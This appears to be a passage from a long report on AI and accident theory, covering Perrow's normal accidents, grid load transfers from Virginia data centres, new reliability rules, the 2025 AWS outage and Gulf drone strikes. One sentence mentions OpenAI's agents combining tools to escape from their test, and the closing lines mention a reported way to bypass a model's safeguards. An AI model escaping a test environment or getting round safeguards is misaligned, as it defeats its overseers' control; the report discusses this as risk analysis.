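Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Because models are opaque, operators may not recognise a near miss and learn from it. Many AI systems also act very fast, so in financial trading or on a battlefield, a human supervisor may have no time to stop them. Competition makes this worse, because a slower, safer system may lose to a faster one.

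Maas allows for exceptions. A biased model that advises judges on sentencing does harm, but the courts act slowly, which gives people a chance to spot the errors. In fields such as health care and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety, so they have a reason to share what they learn. He suggests making systems slower, less opaque or less closely connected, and using a variety of designs so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. He admits these remedies are speculative.

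Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, agree that AI is complex but disagree about how tightly it is coupled. Their version of Perrow's chart places the AI of the time among loosely coupled technologies, because few systems passed one model's output directly to another. They expected future AI to be both complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. They also add two properties that Perrow's chart lacks. AI is easy to obtain, so it can fail in places around the world. It is also incomplete, since a model usually works only up to some level of accuracy, which would be unacceptable in a nuclear plant.

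Both papers somewhat conflate opacity with complexity. Bianchi and colleagues mention the 175 billion parameters (weights) of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, but Perrow's complexity concerns unexpected interactions between failures, not the number of parts. A very large model that only suggested titles for poems would be opaque without being dangerous. Perrow's list of traits does include "limited understanding", so opacity contributes to complexity. But a model becomes complex in his full sense mainly when its errors can combine with the faults and habits of the people and systems around it.

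Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, try to turn the theory into a procedure. An assessor rates the coupling and complexity of each thing an AI system controls, and a grid converts the two ratings into a risk of a system accident, from "low" for loose coupling with linear interactions to "catastrophic" for tight coupling with complex interactions. The assessor also records how long an output takes to have an effect, how much of the system's state people can observe, how often anyone looks, and how easily an operator could correct a fault. These four measures would have been useful in Ohio, where the control room had almost an hour but couldn't observe what was happening.

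Under this procedure, the hospital from the earlier sections should keep a backup that doesn't use AI, such as the clerks and their telephone, if a fault is hard to correct and the hospital can't take the system offline.

The results are sometimes odd. Williams and Yampolskiy apply the procedure to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users taught it to produce hate speech. They rate Tay "catastrophic" on the grid, although the worst damage they list is to Microsoft's reputation. The grid measures how prone a system is to accidents, and a separate score covers the harm, so "catastrophic" is a misleading label. They also give Tay only 2 out of 5 for ease of correction, although they note that Microsoft could switch it off with no practical downside, which should earn a high score by their own definition.

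### High reliability and the question of design

While Perrow was writing about accidents, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues were studying organisations that seemed to avoid them. They looked at American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers, which had handled dangerous work for years with very few disasters. They credited constant training, close attention to small problems, and a willingness to let front-line staff make decisions. Their findings also suggest a way out of Perrow's dilemma because, as Williams and Yampolskiy explain it, such an organisation can leave decisions to the people on the spot as long as everyone shares the same goals.

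Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation begins with good habits and then drifts from them, because each shortcut that causes no accident makes the next one look reasonable. High-reliability theory explains the period when those habits hold, and Perrow's theory explains what happens when a sudden emergency strikes after they have decayed.

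AI companies probably can't borrow much of this. La Porte and Roberts found that one feature of reliable organisations was a stable technical process, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) are sceptical even about older industries. They argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

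Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes a third view, called system safety. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that both older theories treat coupling and complexity as properties of an industry, even though engineers choose them for each design. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, which is the reason not to build everything this way.

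Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's point that backups can provide less safety than expected. Engineers on the space shuttle Challenger relied on a second rubber seal in case the first failed, but the cold affected both, and believing they had a backup made managers more willing to launch. But Leveson and colleagues deny that safety always requires more equipment, and argue that removing the hazard is usually cheaper and more effective.

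In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from the system safety tradition, which treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view of safety.

### Can anyone refute Perrow?

Leveson and colleagues also say that Perrow's predictions are wrong. He puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous corner of his chart, but no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. He places mining and manufacturing in safer positions, but mining has always been dangerous, and oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents.

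The criticism is only partly fair. Perrow's chart lists chemical plants separately from most manufacturing and puts them in the dangerous corner, near the nuclear plants. His theory is about one kind of accident, not the total number of accidents. He says that most accidents in mines are ordinary failures of parts, so a high death rate in mining doesn't contradict him.

But this defence makes the theory very hard to test. If a complex, tightly coupled system has a long safe record, Perrow can say that normal accidents are rare, and if it has a disaster, he can say that it wasn't a normal accident. He says this about Chernobyl, Bhopal, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, all of which he blames on large, avoidable mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues, who support the theory, write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. The definition of a normal accident needs work if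 the theory's author and its supporters disagree about whether Chernobyl was one.

The Ohio blackout is just as hard to classify. It looks like a system accident because a software fault, overgrown trees and an analyst's absence at lunch combined in a way that nobody had foreseen, but it also looks preventable because FirstEnergy could have trimmed the trees.

Perrow himself concedes, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote from his book, that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were partly from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, his chart fits the accident record because he based it partly on that record. He suggests testing the scheme on systems he hadn't examined, and Leveson and colleagues recommend classifying actual designs instead of whole industries.

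The procedure that Williams and Yampolskiy propose could provide such a test for AI, since an assessor can score a system before it fails and then see what happens. But they tried it on only three systems: the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, Tay, and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Only the Roomba provided a small test, because Tay had already failed and HAL is fictional. They estimated that a Roomba could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage, but had to add a footnote because a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

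So the claim that serious AI accidents are inevitable rests on an analogy with a theory that nobody has properly tested. But designs with more complexity and less slack are harder to analyse beforehand and harder to manage in a crisis, a more modest claim that Leveson and colleagues also accept.

### Whether people saw it coming

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a different argument against the idea of the normal accident. They argue that most of the great disasters were foreseeable rather than freak combinations of events. People inside the organisations knew about the hazards, but pressure and bad incentives kept them from acting. Engineers warned against launching Challenger in the cold. Silicon Valley Bank's own risk staff found that rising interest rates could hurt it badly, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed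 about two and a half years later.

They see the same habits in AI companies, such as rushing to release, hiding bad news and leaving the last check to the user. Above all, they object to treating a good benchmark score as proof of safety, because a system can do harm even when every part works as intended. For example, one American health care model, meant to identify the patients who needed the most help, used past spending to measure need. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

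Kroll and colleagues don't count the warnings that came to nothing, so we can't tell from their argument how well warnings predict disasters. Almost any large organisation has someone who has warned about something. Perrow makes a similar complaint about accident investigators, who find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, but never visit the plants where A and B were present and nothing happened. Kroll and colleagues' advice to look into warnings is still sound, because doing so is usually a small burden compared with a disaster.

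They also offer a precedent from the software industry. Site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, gives each service an "error budget", an amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. If the service uses up the budget, engineers can delay new features until it recovers. Managers can overrule them, but not without consequences. The method works well when the loss is an hour of downtime, but it doesn't carry over easily to drug pumps, because no hospital would agree in advance to tolerate a certain number of overdoses.

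### Where the data centre, the model and the agent belong

A data centre belongs fairly near the dam on Perrow's chart. It is tightly coupled, because the chips need continuous power and cooling, and the only substitutes are the batteries, generators and spare cooling that its designers installed. But its interactions are mostly linear: power runs the cooling, the cooling protects the chips, and the engineers know the order in which things will stop. It moves towards the complex side when its automatic controls respond to disturbances on the grid, because the grid then responds to the data centre. A supplier can loosen the coupling for its customers by moving their work to other buildings, as long as those buildings have room. If they're already running at 85%, the supplier has the same problem as in the example of the ten generators.

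A hosted model counts as complex because nobody can fully trace how it produces an answer. Its many customers also share any flaw in it, which matches one of Perrow's traits of complexity, a common part that several others rely on. How tightly coupled the model is depends on the customer. If it drafts replies that a clerk reads before sending, it is loosely coupled, like the university, because a bad draft can wait while the clerk writes a better one. If the hospital gets rid of the clerks, the same model becomes more tightly coupled.

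An agent is the hardest to place. It is complex for the same reason as the model, and also because it can combine its tools in ways nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from their test. Its coupling is mixed by Perrow's criteria. It can move from one step to the next in seconds, which is a sign of tight coupling, but it rarely has to follow a fixed order and can usually find another method if one fails, which Perrow would count as loose. Alternative methods help factory operators recover, but when the agent itself has gone wrong, they help the failure continue, so they shouldn't count as slack. An agent that can spend money or change other computers without approval therefore belongs in the dangerous corner, with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, while one that can only propose changes belongs much lower on the coupling scale.

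This means that how tightly an agent is coupled depends largely on its design, as Leveson would expect. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen, where the user approves each operation before the system carries it out. That helps only if the user thinks about what they are approving. Maas warns that people come to trust automatic systems and approve wrong actions out of habit, and Kroll and colleagues add that the person at the screen then takes the blame. If the hospital's agent made 2,000 bookings a day and a clerk spent five seconds on each, approving them would take nearly three hours, and the clerk would probably not be reading much by the end.

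A delay may work better than a question. The hospital could hold each booking for an hour before confirming it to the patient, so that a clerk who noticed several appointments on impossible dates could cancel the whole batch. Like the late neutrons in the reactor, the delay would give people time to act, but it wouldn't make the original error rarer. An hour's delay wouldn't help with the drug pumps, because many doses can't wait that long.

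## Data centres as a hazard to the power grid

A data centre's automatic controls can disturb the grid even when they all work as designed. In July 2024, and again in July 2026, a transmission line failed in Virginia and its protection dealt with the fault correctly, but many nearby data centres switched from the grid to backup power at almost the same time. Their servers kept running, but power stations were suddenly producing much more electricity than anyone was using.

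Engineers call this a load transfer. These data centres had too little ride-through, which is the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Load transfer is one of the best-measured ways in which data centres that run AI could harm people who never use it, although much of the computing in them is unrelated to AI.

### From a short fault to a large loss of demand

When a power line breaks or touches something, current escapes and the voltage drops across the surrounding area. Circuit breakers at the two ends of the line disconnect it, usually within a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers. Many faults, such as those from lightning, are temporary, so the controls then switch the line back on in case the fault has gone. If it hasn't, the voltage dips again and the breakers disconnect the line again.

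A dip this short can crash a computer, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which immediately supply power from batteries or a flywheel. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grid, describes how each type then behaves. A battery system normally returns the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. A flywheel system starts a diesel engine, and the site usually stays on it until someone switches the site back to the grid by hand.

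Some sites also count voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute switch the site to backup power, where it stays until staff reconnect it to the grid. This is sensible for a single building, since three dips in a minute may mean the grid is about to fail altogether. But if neighbouring sites use similar settings, they all disconnect from the grid at the same time.

The sudden loss of demand raises both the frequency and the voltage of the grid. North American generators turn in step, so the current alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz). When demand disappears, the surplus power speeds the generators up and the frequency rises. The voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines while equipment that supports the voltage under heavy load, such as capacitor banks, is still switched on. If the frequency or voltage rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause more of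 it to disconnect.

### Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects against surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The controls at each end repeatedly reconnected the line, which turned one fault into six in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage in the area fell to 25–40% of normal for 42–66 milliseconds, or about a third of a second in total across the six dips.

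About 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand left the grid. Since 1,000 megawatts is enough for roughly 750,000 homes (Marshall, 2026, *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*), this was like losing the demand of over a million homes. No single site was large enough to matter much, as the demand came from about 60 data centre loads, the largest of which was 85 megawatts (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*).

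Most of the lost demand, about 1,260 megawatts, dropped off at the third dip, sixteen seconds after the first, and didn't return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to how the line's repeated reconnection interacted with the data centres' dip counters. This resembles Perrow's interactive complexity, because each protective scheme worked as intended but nobody had planned for the combination.

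The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above its nominal value, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous. It was concerned that planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden loss of this much demand.

### Virginia, July 2026

The next large failure began at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, when a wire pulled out of its metal sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the connection overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states, and of Dominion, the local utility. The breakers cleared every fault within two or three cycles of the current, or at most a twentieth of a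 second, but about 3,800 megawatts of data centre demand still moved to backup power.

PJM calls this the largest load transfer it has experienced. The two earlier transfers, in July 2024 and February 2025, were about 1,500 megawatts each.

PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* describes data centres disconnecting from the grid in two waves. The voltage rose when data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected, and the high voltage caused sites using another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM quickly told power stations to reduce their output, and the imbalance was back within its limit in nine minutes, well within the thirty that the standard allows. The data centres reconnected within half an hour, much sooner than in 2024.

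The published figures for the loss differ mainly because they measure different things. Dominion's figure of 2,970 megawatts covers only the first wave. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) and *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) both give roughly 3,000, which is probably the first wave rounded up. PJM's total of 3,800 covers its whole region, where demand fell by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. Dominion measured a drop of 3,869 in its own area, which is presumably why PJM later wrote of nearly 3.9 gigawatts.

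The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, which is 200 more than Dominion's total and 290 more than PJM's. Some sites from the first wave may have returned to the grid before the second wave left it, but neither organisation has explained the difference. The times don't match either. Dominion puts the second wave at 7:57:40, but PJM's readings show that demand had already fallen by the full 3,779 megawatts by 7:56:45.

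Dominion's timeline suggests another possible cause for the second wave. The line's last two attempts to reconnect failed at 7:57:25 and 7:57:30, so the sites that left the grid ten seconds later had probably just experienced two more voltage dips as well as the high voltage. If the dips made them leave, the second wave had the same cause as the first. High voltage would be a more worrying cause, because it would mean that the first group of data centres made the second group leave, and the process could continue.

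### How close the grid came to a blackout

Neither event caused an outage. Marshall reports no outage in 2024, and PJM Inside Lines reports no significant reliability impacts in 2026. In November, PJM said the same transfers had "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". Both descriptions can be right if the first is about what happened and the second about what might have happened, but PJM was asking for new rules in November and so had an obvious reason to stress the danger.

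The frequency measurements allow a rough check. In 2024 a loss of 1,500 megawatts raised the frequency by 0.047 hertz. If the rise were proportional to the loss, 3,800 megawatts would have raised it by

0.047 × 3,800 / 1,500 = 0.119 hertz

to a peak of 60.119. The measured peak was 60.092, so the rise was almost a quarter smaller than that. The first wave by itself gives 60.093, which looks like a near-perfect match, but this is partly luck. Most of the 2024 loss came in a single step of 1,260 megawatts, and scaling from that step gives 60.111 for the first wave. The relationship isn't strictly proportional anyway, because many generators ignore very small changes in frequency and start to correct larger ones.

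On any of these calculations, the frequency in Virginia stayed well below the danger level. NERC's standards generally require conventional generators in the eastern grid to stay connected up to 60.5 hertz, and the rise in July 2026 was less than a fifth of the way from the normal 60 hertz to that limit. Every generator from Florida to eastern Canada helps to absorb a change in frequency, but a rise in voltage is more local, so fewer machines can help. During the July event, one generator close to the data centres shifted its reactive power (the part of the flow that supports voltage and does no useful work) by 266 megavars to hold the voltage down. If that generator had disconnected, the voltage would have risen further.

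This happened on a much larger scale in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Voltages in southern Spain were already high when several generating plants disconnected, some of them to protect themselves from the high voltage. Many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again when they disconnected, which caused more plants to disconnect. The frequency then fell because too little generation remained, and the connection to France tripped. Less than half a minute after the first large plant disconnected, both countries had lost power across their mainlands. Most customers didn't get it back until that evening or night.

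An expert panel from the European grid operators' association traced the Iberian blackout to cascading overvoltages. Data centres did not cause it, since the equipment that disconnected was generation rather than demand. The blackout is relevant because PJM describes the beginning of a similar loop, in which equipment disconnects, the voltage rises and more equipment disconnects. This report classes such a loop as a runaway failure, not just a cascade.

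In Virginia the loop stopped after one round. If the high voltage did cause the second wave, each megawatt disconnected in the first wave led to about 0.37 of a megawatt in the second (1,099 / 2,970), a reproduction number well below 1. At the same ratio, the failure would have died out at about 4,700 megawatts, but automatic controls and operators stopped it sooner by disconnecting capacitor banks. We can predict little about the next event from this one ratio, because the number of sites that disconnect depends on how many have their limits set just above the voltage that the first wave produces, and no one knew that beforehand.

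### The smaller margin in Texas

The Texas grid has only weak connections to its neighbours, so a sudden loss of demand that the eastern grid can absorb is more dangerous there. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, has calculated that it can lose up to 3,200 megawatts of demand at once and keep the frequency stable, which is less than Virginia lost in July 2026.

ERCOT has reported no event in Texas that came close to the limit, but smaller ones are common. ERCOT (2025) identified thirteen between 2020 and 2023 in which a fault led to a significant reduction in one or more large loads. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) mentions many more since October 2022, in which the grid's protection had worked as designed. This matches the pattern in Virginia, where routine faults led to an unusual response.

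Many of these loads, however, were cryptocurrency mines. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, reviewed a series of the Texas events and found that every load involved was a mine. At that time, ERCOT had not identified any case in which a large traditional data centre cut its demand because of a dip. Mines are a poor proxy for AI data centres. According to CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an international association of power engineers, mines typically have no backup supply, so they shut down instead of transferring their load.

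In June 2026 ERCOT finished assessing how its large loads would behave in a voltage dip. ERCOT (2026) reported that four groups lacked enough ride-through and could cause a loss above the 3,200-megawatt limit, mainly because of computing loads. ERCOT slides published by NERC (2026) in February showed 5,728 megawatts of large load in operation, so exceeding the limit would have meant losing more than half of that at once. The separate peaks of Dominion's two main data-centre clusters in Virginia add up to about 6,400 megawatts. The drop in July 2026 was 60% of that, so losing more than half at once is plausible when the sites are close together.

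The margin will shrink as more sites connect. According to ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026), submitted in April, developers have started the process of connecting more than 410,000 megawatts of large loads by 2030. That is about four times the demand of PJM's region on the morning of the July event. The number is not a forecast, because ERCOT doesn't know how many of these projects will be built and developers often apply in several places for a single site.

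ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* explains that a sudden loss of demand in one area can push extra power onto the lines leading out of it. ERCOT has therefore lowered the amount of power it allows on some lines. This precaution holds back power stations that could otherwise run, and Texans pay for it even when nothing fails.

### Power swings from AI training

Load transfers depend on a site's electrical equipment, whatever its servers are computing. AI training creates a different problem because thousands of chips work on the same step at once, then pause to exchange results before starting the next. Their power use rises and falls together, and in a large data centre these swings can reach many megawatts.

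Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement*, explain why this concerns ERCOT. A power station's turbine and generator share a long steel shaft, which twists slightly and springs back at certain natural frequencies. If demand on the grid varies at one of those frequencies, each variation can add to the twist, just as well-timed pushes send a child on a swing higher. Variations from computing loads are hard to design around because they are persistent, cover a wide range of frequencies and can change over time. A site found to be harmless today may not be harmless during the next training run.

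Yazdanpanah (2025), in *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, reports power oscillations of about 40 megawatts in Texas in July 2024, and of about 50 megawatts in October, at around 23 cycles a second. ERCOT (2026) lists two further cases in Dominion's territory. It also cites the Mohave power station in Nevada, where electrical oscillations broke a generator shaft in 1970. Computing loads played no part in that failure, and Zhang and Rose describe their effect on generator shafts as potential.

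None of this proves that AI training produced the observed swings. The Texas oscillations appeared in readings from large loads, a category that includes mines and other data centres, and a faulty power supply can oscillate no matter what it powers. But the companies that train models take the problem seriously. Marshall mentions a 2025 paper in which scientists at Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned that AI power swings could physically damage grid equipment.

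### How much of the load is AI?

Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of the load in the Virginia events was AI. NERC described the load in 2024 as exclusively "data center-type", which covers everything from AI training clusters to ordinary file storage. Dominion claims in its part of Wharton's presentation that northern Virginia's data centres process 70% of the world's internet traffic. That figure is hard to verify, but the region was certainly a centre of ordinary computing long before ChatGPT, and most of the sites that disconnected from the grid in 2024 were probably not running AI.

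The share was probably larger in 2026, but any figure would be a guess. In May 2026 NERC asked grid planners to find out what each site was used for and, for sites with several uses, to record the percentages for AI training, inference (running a trained model), ordinary computing and cryptocurrency. Planners probably did not already have this information.

They also lacked more basic information. In September 2025 NERC sent utilities and grid operators a lower-level alert about large loads, with questions to answer. From their answers, it found that modelling tools could not predict how 25,504 of the 33,282 megawatts of data centre load it evaluated (77%) would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. That load would not necessarily disconnect, since some of the sites may have excellent ride-through, but operators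 would learn this only when a disturbance occurred.

The distinction between AI and other computing matters less for the present hazard than for its growth. A server that hosts a shop's website and one that runs a chatbot can have the same kind of backup supply and disconnect from the grid at the same voltage dip. But AI is a large part of why developers want to build so many more data centres. PJM serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computing load today and forecasts additions of up to 30,000 megawatts by 2030. If the same share of load disconnected in a disturbance, the amount lost would grow with the total.

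### The alerts and the new rules

In May 2026, NERC followed up with a Level 3 alert, its highest grade, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. An energy analyst whom Marshall interviewed said it was only the third Level 3 alert in the organisation's history. The alert sets out seven "essential actions" for utilities and grid operators. They should collect each data centre's backup and protection settings, study what would happen if groups of sites disconnected from the grid at the same time, and test new sites before they open, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10%. They should also install fault recorders and be able to contact data centre operators in an emergency.

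None of the actions is mandatory, and the alert imposes no penalty for ignoring them, but recipients had to report their progress by 3 August. Contrary to the alert, NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes them as actions that companies "must implement". The alert went to the companies that run the grid, not to data centre owners, because NERC had no authority over the owners.

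On 16 July, six days before the largest transfer, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year and to propose criteria for registering the companies responsible for those loads (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). Generators and transmission owners have been under such standards for about two decades. FERC could do this under existing law, without anyone designating data centres as critical infrastructure.

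But the first standards leave out ride-through. Wharton explains that they will cover the conditions for connecting a site and the data planners need to model it, and that minimum ride-through requirements should follow in 2027. This order makes some sense, because it is hard to write a good limit for equipment whose behaviour nobody can predict. It also means the first federal standards would not have required any data centre to stay connected in July.

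Texas acted sooner. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, began work on the problem in 2023, and in July 2026 the state approved a rule, NOGRR 282, that sets the voltage and frequency ranges within which large computing loads must stay connected. Utility Dive notes that the rule doesn't immediately penalise sites that fail to stay connected. According to Henry, a NERC working group has recommended the Texas limits as the baseline for the rest of the country.

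PJM also announced its own proposal on 8 September without waiting for the national standard. David Souder, who oversees PJM's system operations, called the recent pattern "unsustainable" (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*, 2026). PJM filed the proposal with FERC on 16 November. It would apply to computing loads of 50 megawatts or more, and PJM claims that the July event would have had smaller effects if the sites had complied with it. NERC made a separate filing that month, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

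### The industry's objection

The Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, accepts that ride-through matters but objects to regulators' approach. In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of March, it opposed adopting the Texas rule quickly without "a much more substantiated, engineered solution". It wanted engineers from both sides to work through the options first, and Google supported its comments. According to ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of 27 March, the coalition also asked that the voltage limits apply only to the computing equipment or to 70% of a site's load. The rest is largely cooling, which runs on motors that respond differently to a dip. The coalition's technical point is reasonable, because a server that rides through a dip will soon overheat if its cooling cuts out.

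The coalition also told Marshall in May that new standards should not "single out one industry", and that it knew of no load transfers in Texas caused by data centres. ESIG's findings on the earlier events support the second claim if cryptocurrency mines don't count as data centres. NERC often counts them, so the two sides can disagree about whether data centres caused those events.

In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of 11 March, ERCOT answered the first complaint. It conceded that three of the recent events had involved other kinds of load, but argued that computing equipment trips or moves to backup power during shallow dips that traditional factories mostly ride through. If that is right, a rule for computing loads targets a behaviour more than an industry. PJM also has a precedent. Wind and solar farms once disconnected during minor disturbances because of similar settings in their electronics,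 and in 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them.

In May the coalition also said that better communication between NERC, utilities and data centres had "greatly reduced" load transfers in Virginia, and in some cases eliminated them. Eleven weeks later the state had the largest load transfer PJM has ever recorded. Better communication did not keep the sites connected, though it may have helped with smaller events or with reconnecting the sites, which happened much faster than in 2024.

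FERC will now consider the dispute over cost and timing. Under PJM's proposal, from 16 January 2027 new sites would have to show that they comply before they connect, while existing sites would have at least another year. If FERC approves the proposal, most of the data centres that disconnected from the grid in July 2026 could keep their present settings until January 2028.

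## Faults in shared clouds and shared models

When the Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid, their servers kept running on backup power, so the companies that rented them had little reason to notice. In October 2025, services running in data centres in the same part of Virginia failed for most of a day, although the buildings had power.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers, storage and databases. One of its databases, DynamoDB, serves many customers and many of AWS's own services. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses. AWS constantly changes which machines handle the traffic, so it uses software to update the directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports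 that this software emptied the entry for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October.

One program writes plans that list the machines to use, and another puts each plan into the directory. AWS runs three independent copies of the second program, so that losing one doesn't stop the updates. That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but while it was still working, another copy put in a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the other copy deleted the old plan as out of date. This removed every address from the entry and left all three copies unable to make further updates.

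This was a race condition, the same type of error that silenced the alarms in Ohio in 2003. It could happen only with at least two copies of the program running, so the backup AWS had added for safety also made it possible, as Perrow would have expected.

Engineers traced the outage to the directory within fifty minutes and restored the entry by 2:25 am. But the disruption lasted until 2:20 pm, so about twelve of its fourteen and a half hours came after the repair.

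Much of the delay was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. Those already running kept working, but customers couldn't start new ones. AWS's management software checks in with every physical server every few minutes to renew a "lease", and a server without a lease can't accept new work. The check-ins depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since the fault began. When the database came back, the software tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

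AWS calls this congestive collapse. It was a runaway failure because it reinforced itself and would have continued after its original cause was gone. AWS had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting new requests and restarting the management machines. This cleared the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

Another loop began when the system that gives new computers their network settings developed its own backlog, so some computers started without a working connection. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, test each machine and stop using any that don't respond. They tested the new computers too early, removed them, and put them back when a later test succeeded. This switching overloaded the testing system, and its delays triggered the automatic removal of more capacity, much of it healthy. Engineers stopped this at 9:36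 am by turning off the automatic removal.

The outage disrupted Amazon's own streaming services and, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, disabled the messaging app Signal for hours. Callers to companies that used AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. A defect made Redshift, another AWS database, depend on a service in Virginia, so customers worldwide couldn't run queries with certain login details for about an hour and a half. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but received invalid account data and locked out legitimate customers.

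### Drone strikes in the Gulf

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, up to 100 kilometres apart, so that the others can take over if one fails. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Emirates strikes put two of that region's three zones out of action, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, as calling the attacks the first confirmed military action against a cloud company of this size.

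The zones guard against accidents that strike one place at a time, such as a fire, but an enemy can strike several places on the same day. In *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, describes the same problem that the ten generators had. He says Amazon can normally lose one data centre without much trouble, but if it loses several in the same zone, the rest may not have enough capacity for the work.

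The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that these included rented computers, file storage and databases. At the same time, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and call centre, Emirates NBD had delays in telephone and WhatsApp banking, and First Abu Dhabi Bank had intermittent faults online. The payment companies Alaan and Hubpay went down, as did Careem, an app used across the Gulf for taxis and food. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* adds that one bank sent customers to its branches for urgent business, which did little to help the many manual workers who receive their wages and send money home by phone.

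AWS first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day, and it warned customers that recovery would be "prolonged", in a statement that appears in Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). It advised customers to move their work to other regions, but some could not easily do so because data residency rules required them to keep certain data inside a country. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* counts these customers among those affected.

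Even so, Chan notes that the disruption stayed fairly local, unlike earlier AWS software failures. The drones damaged three buildings but mostly affected people in the Gulf, whereas an empty directory entry in Virginia affected people on several continents. Zones and regions are in separate buildings, so they limit physical damage well, but they run much of the same software and sometimes depend on one another in ways nobody notices until something breaks.

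None of the reported failures in the Gulf was clearly an AI failure. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* points out that the American military runs an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on AWS, but the military didn't disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

### When a model disappears

Customers can also lose access to a model while the cloud it runs on is working normally. Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on computer security. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

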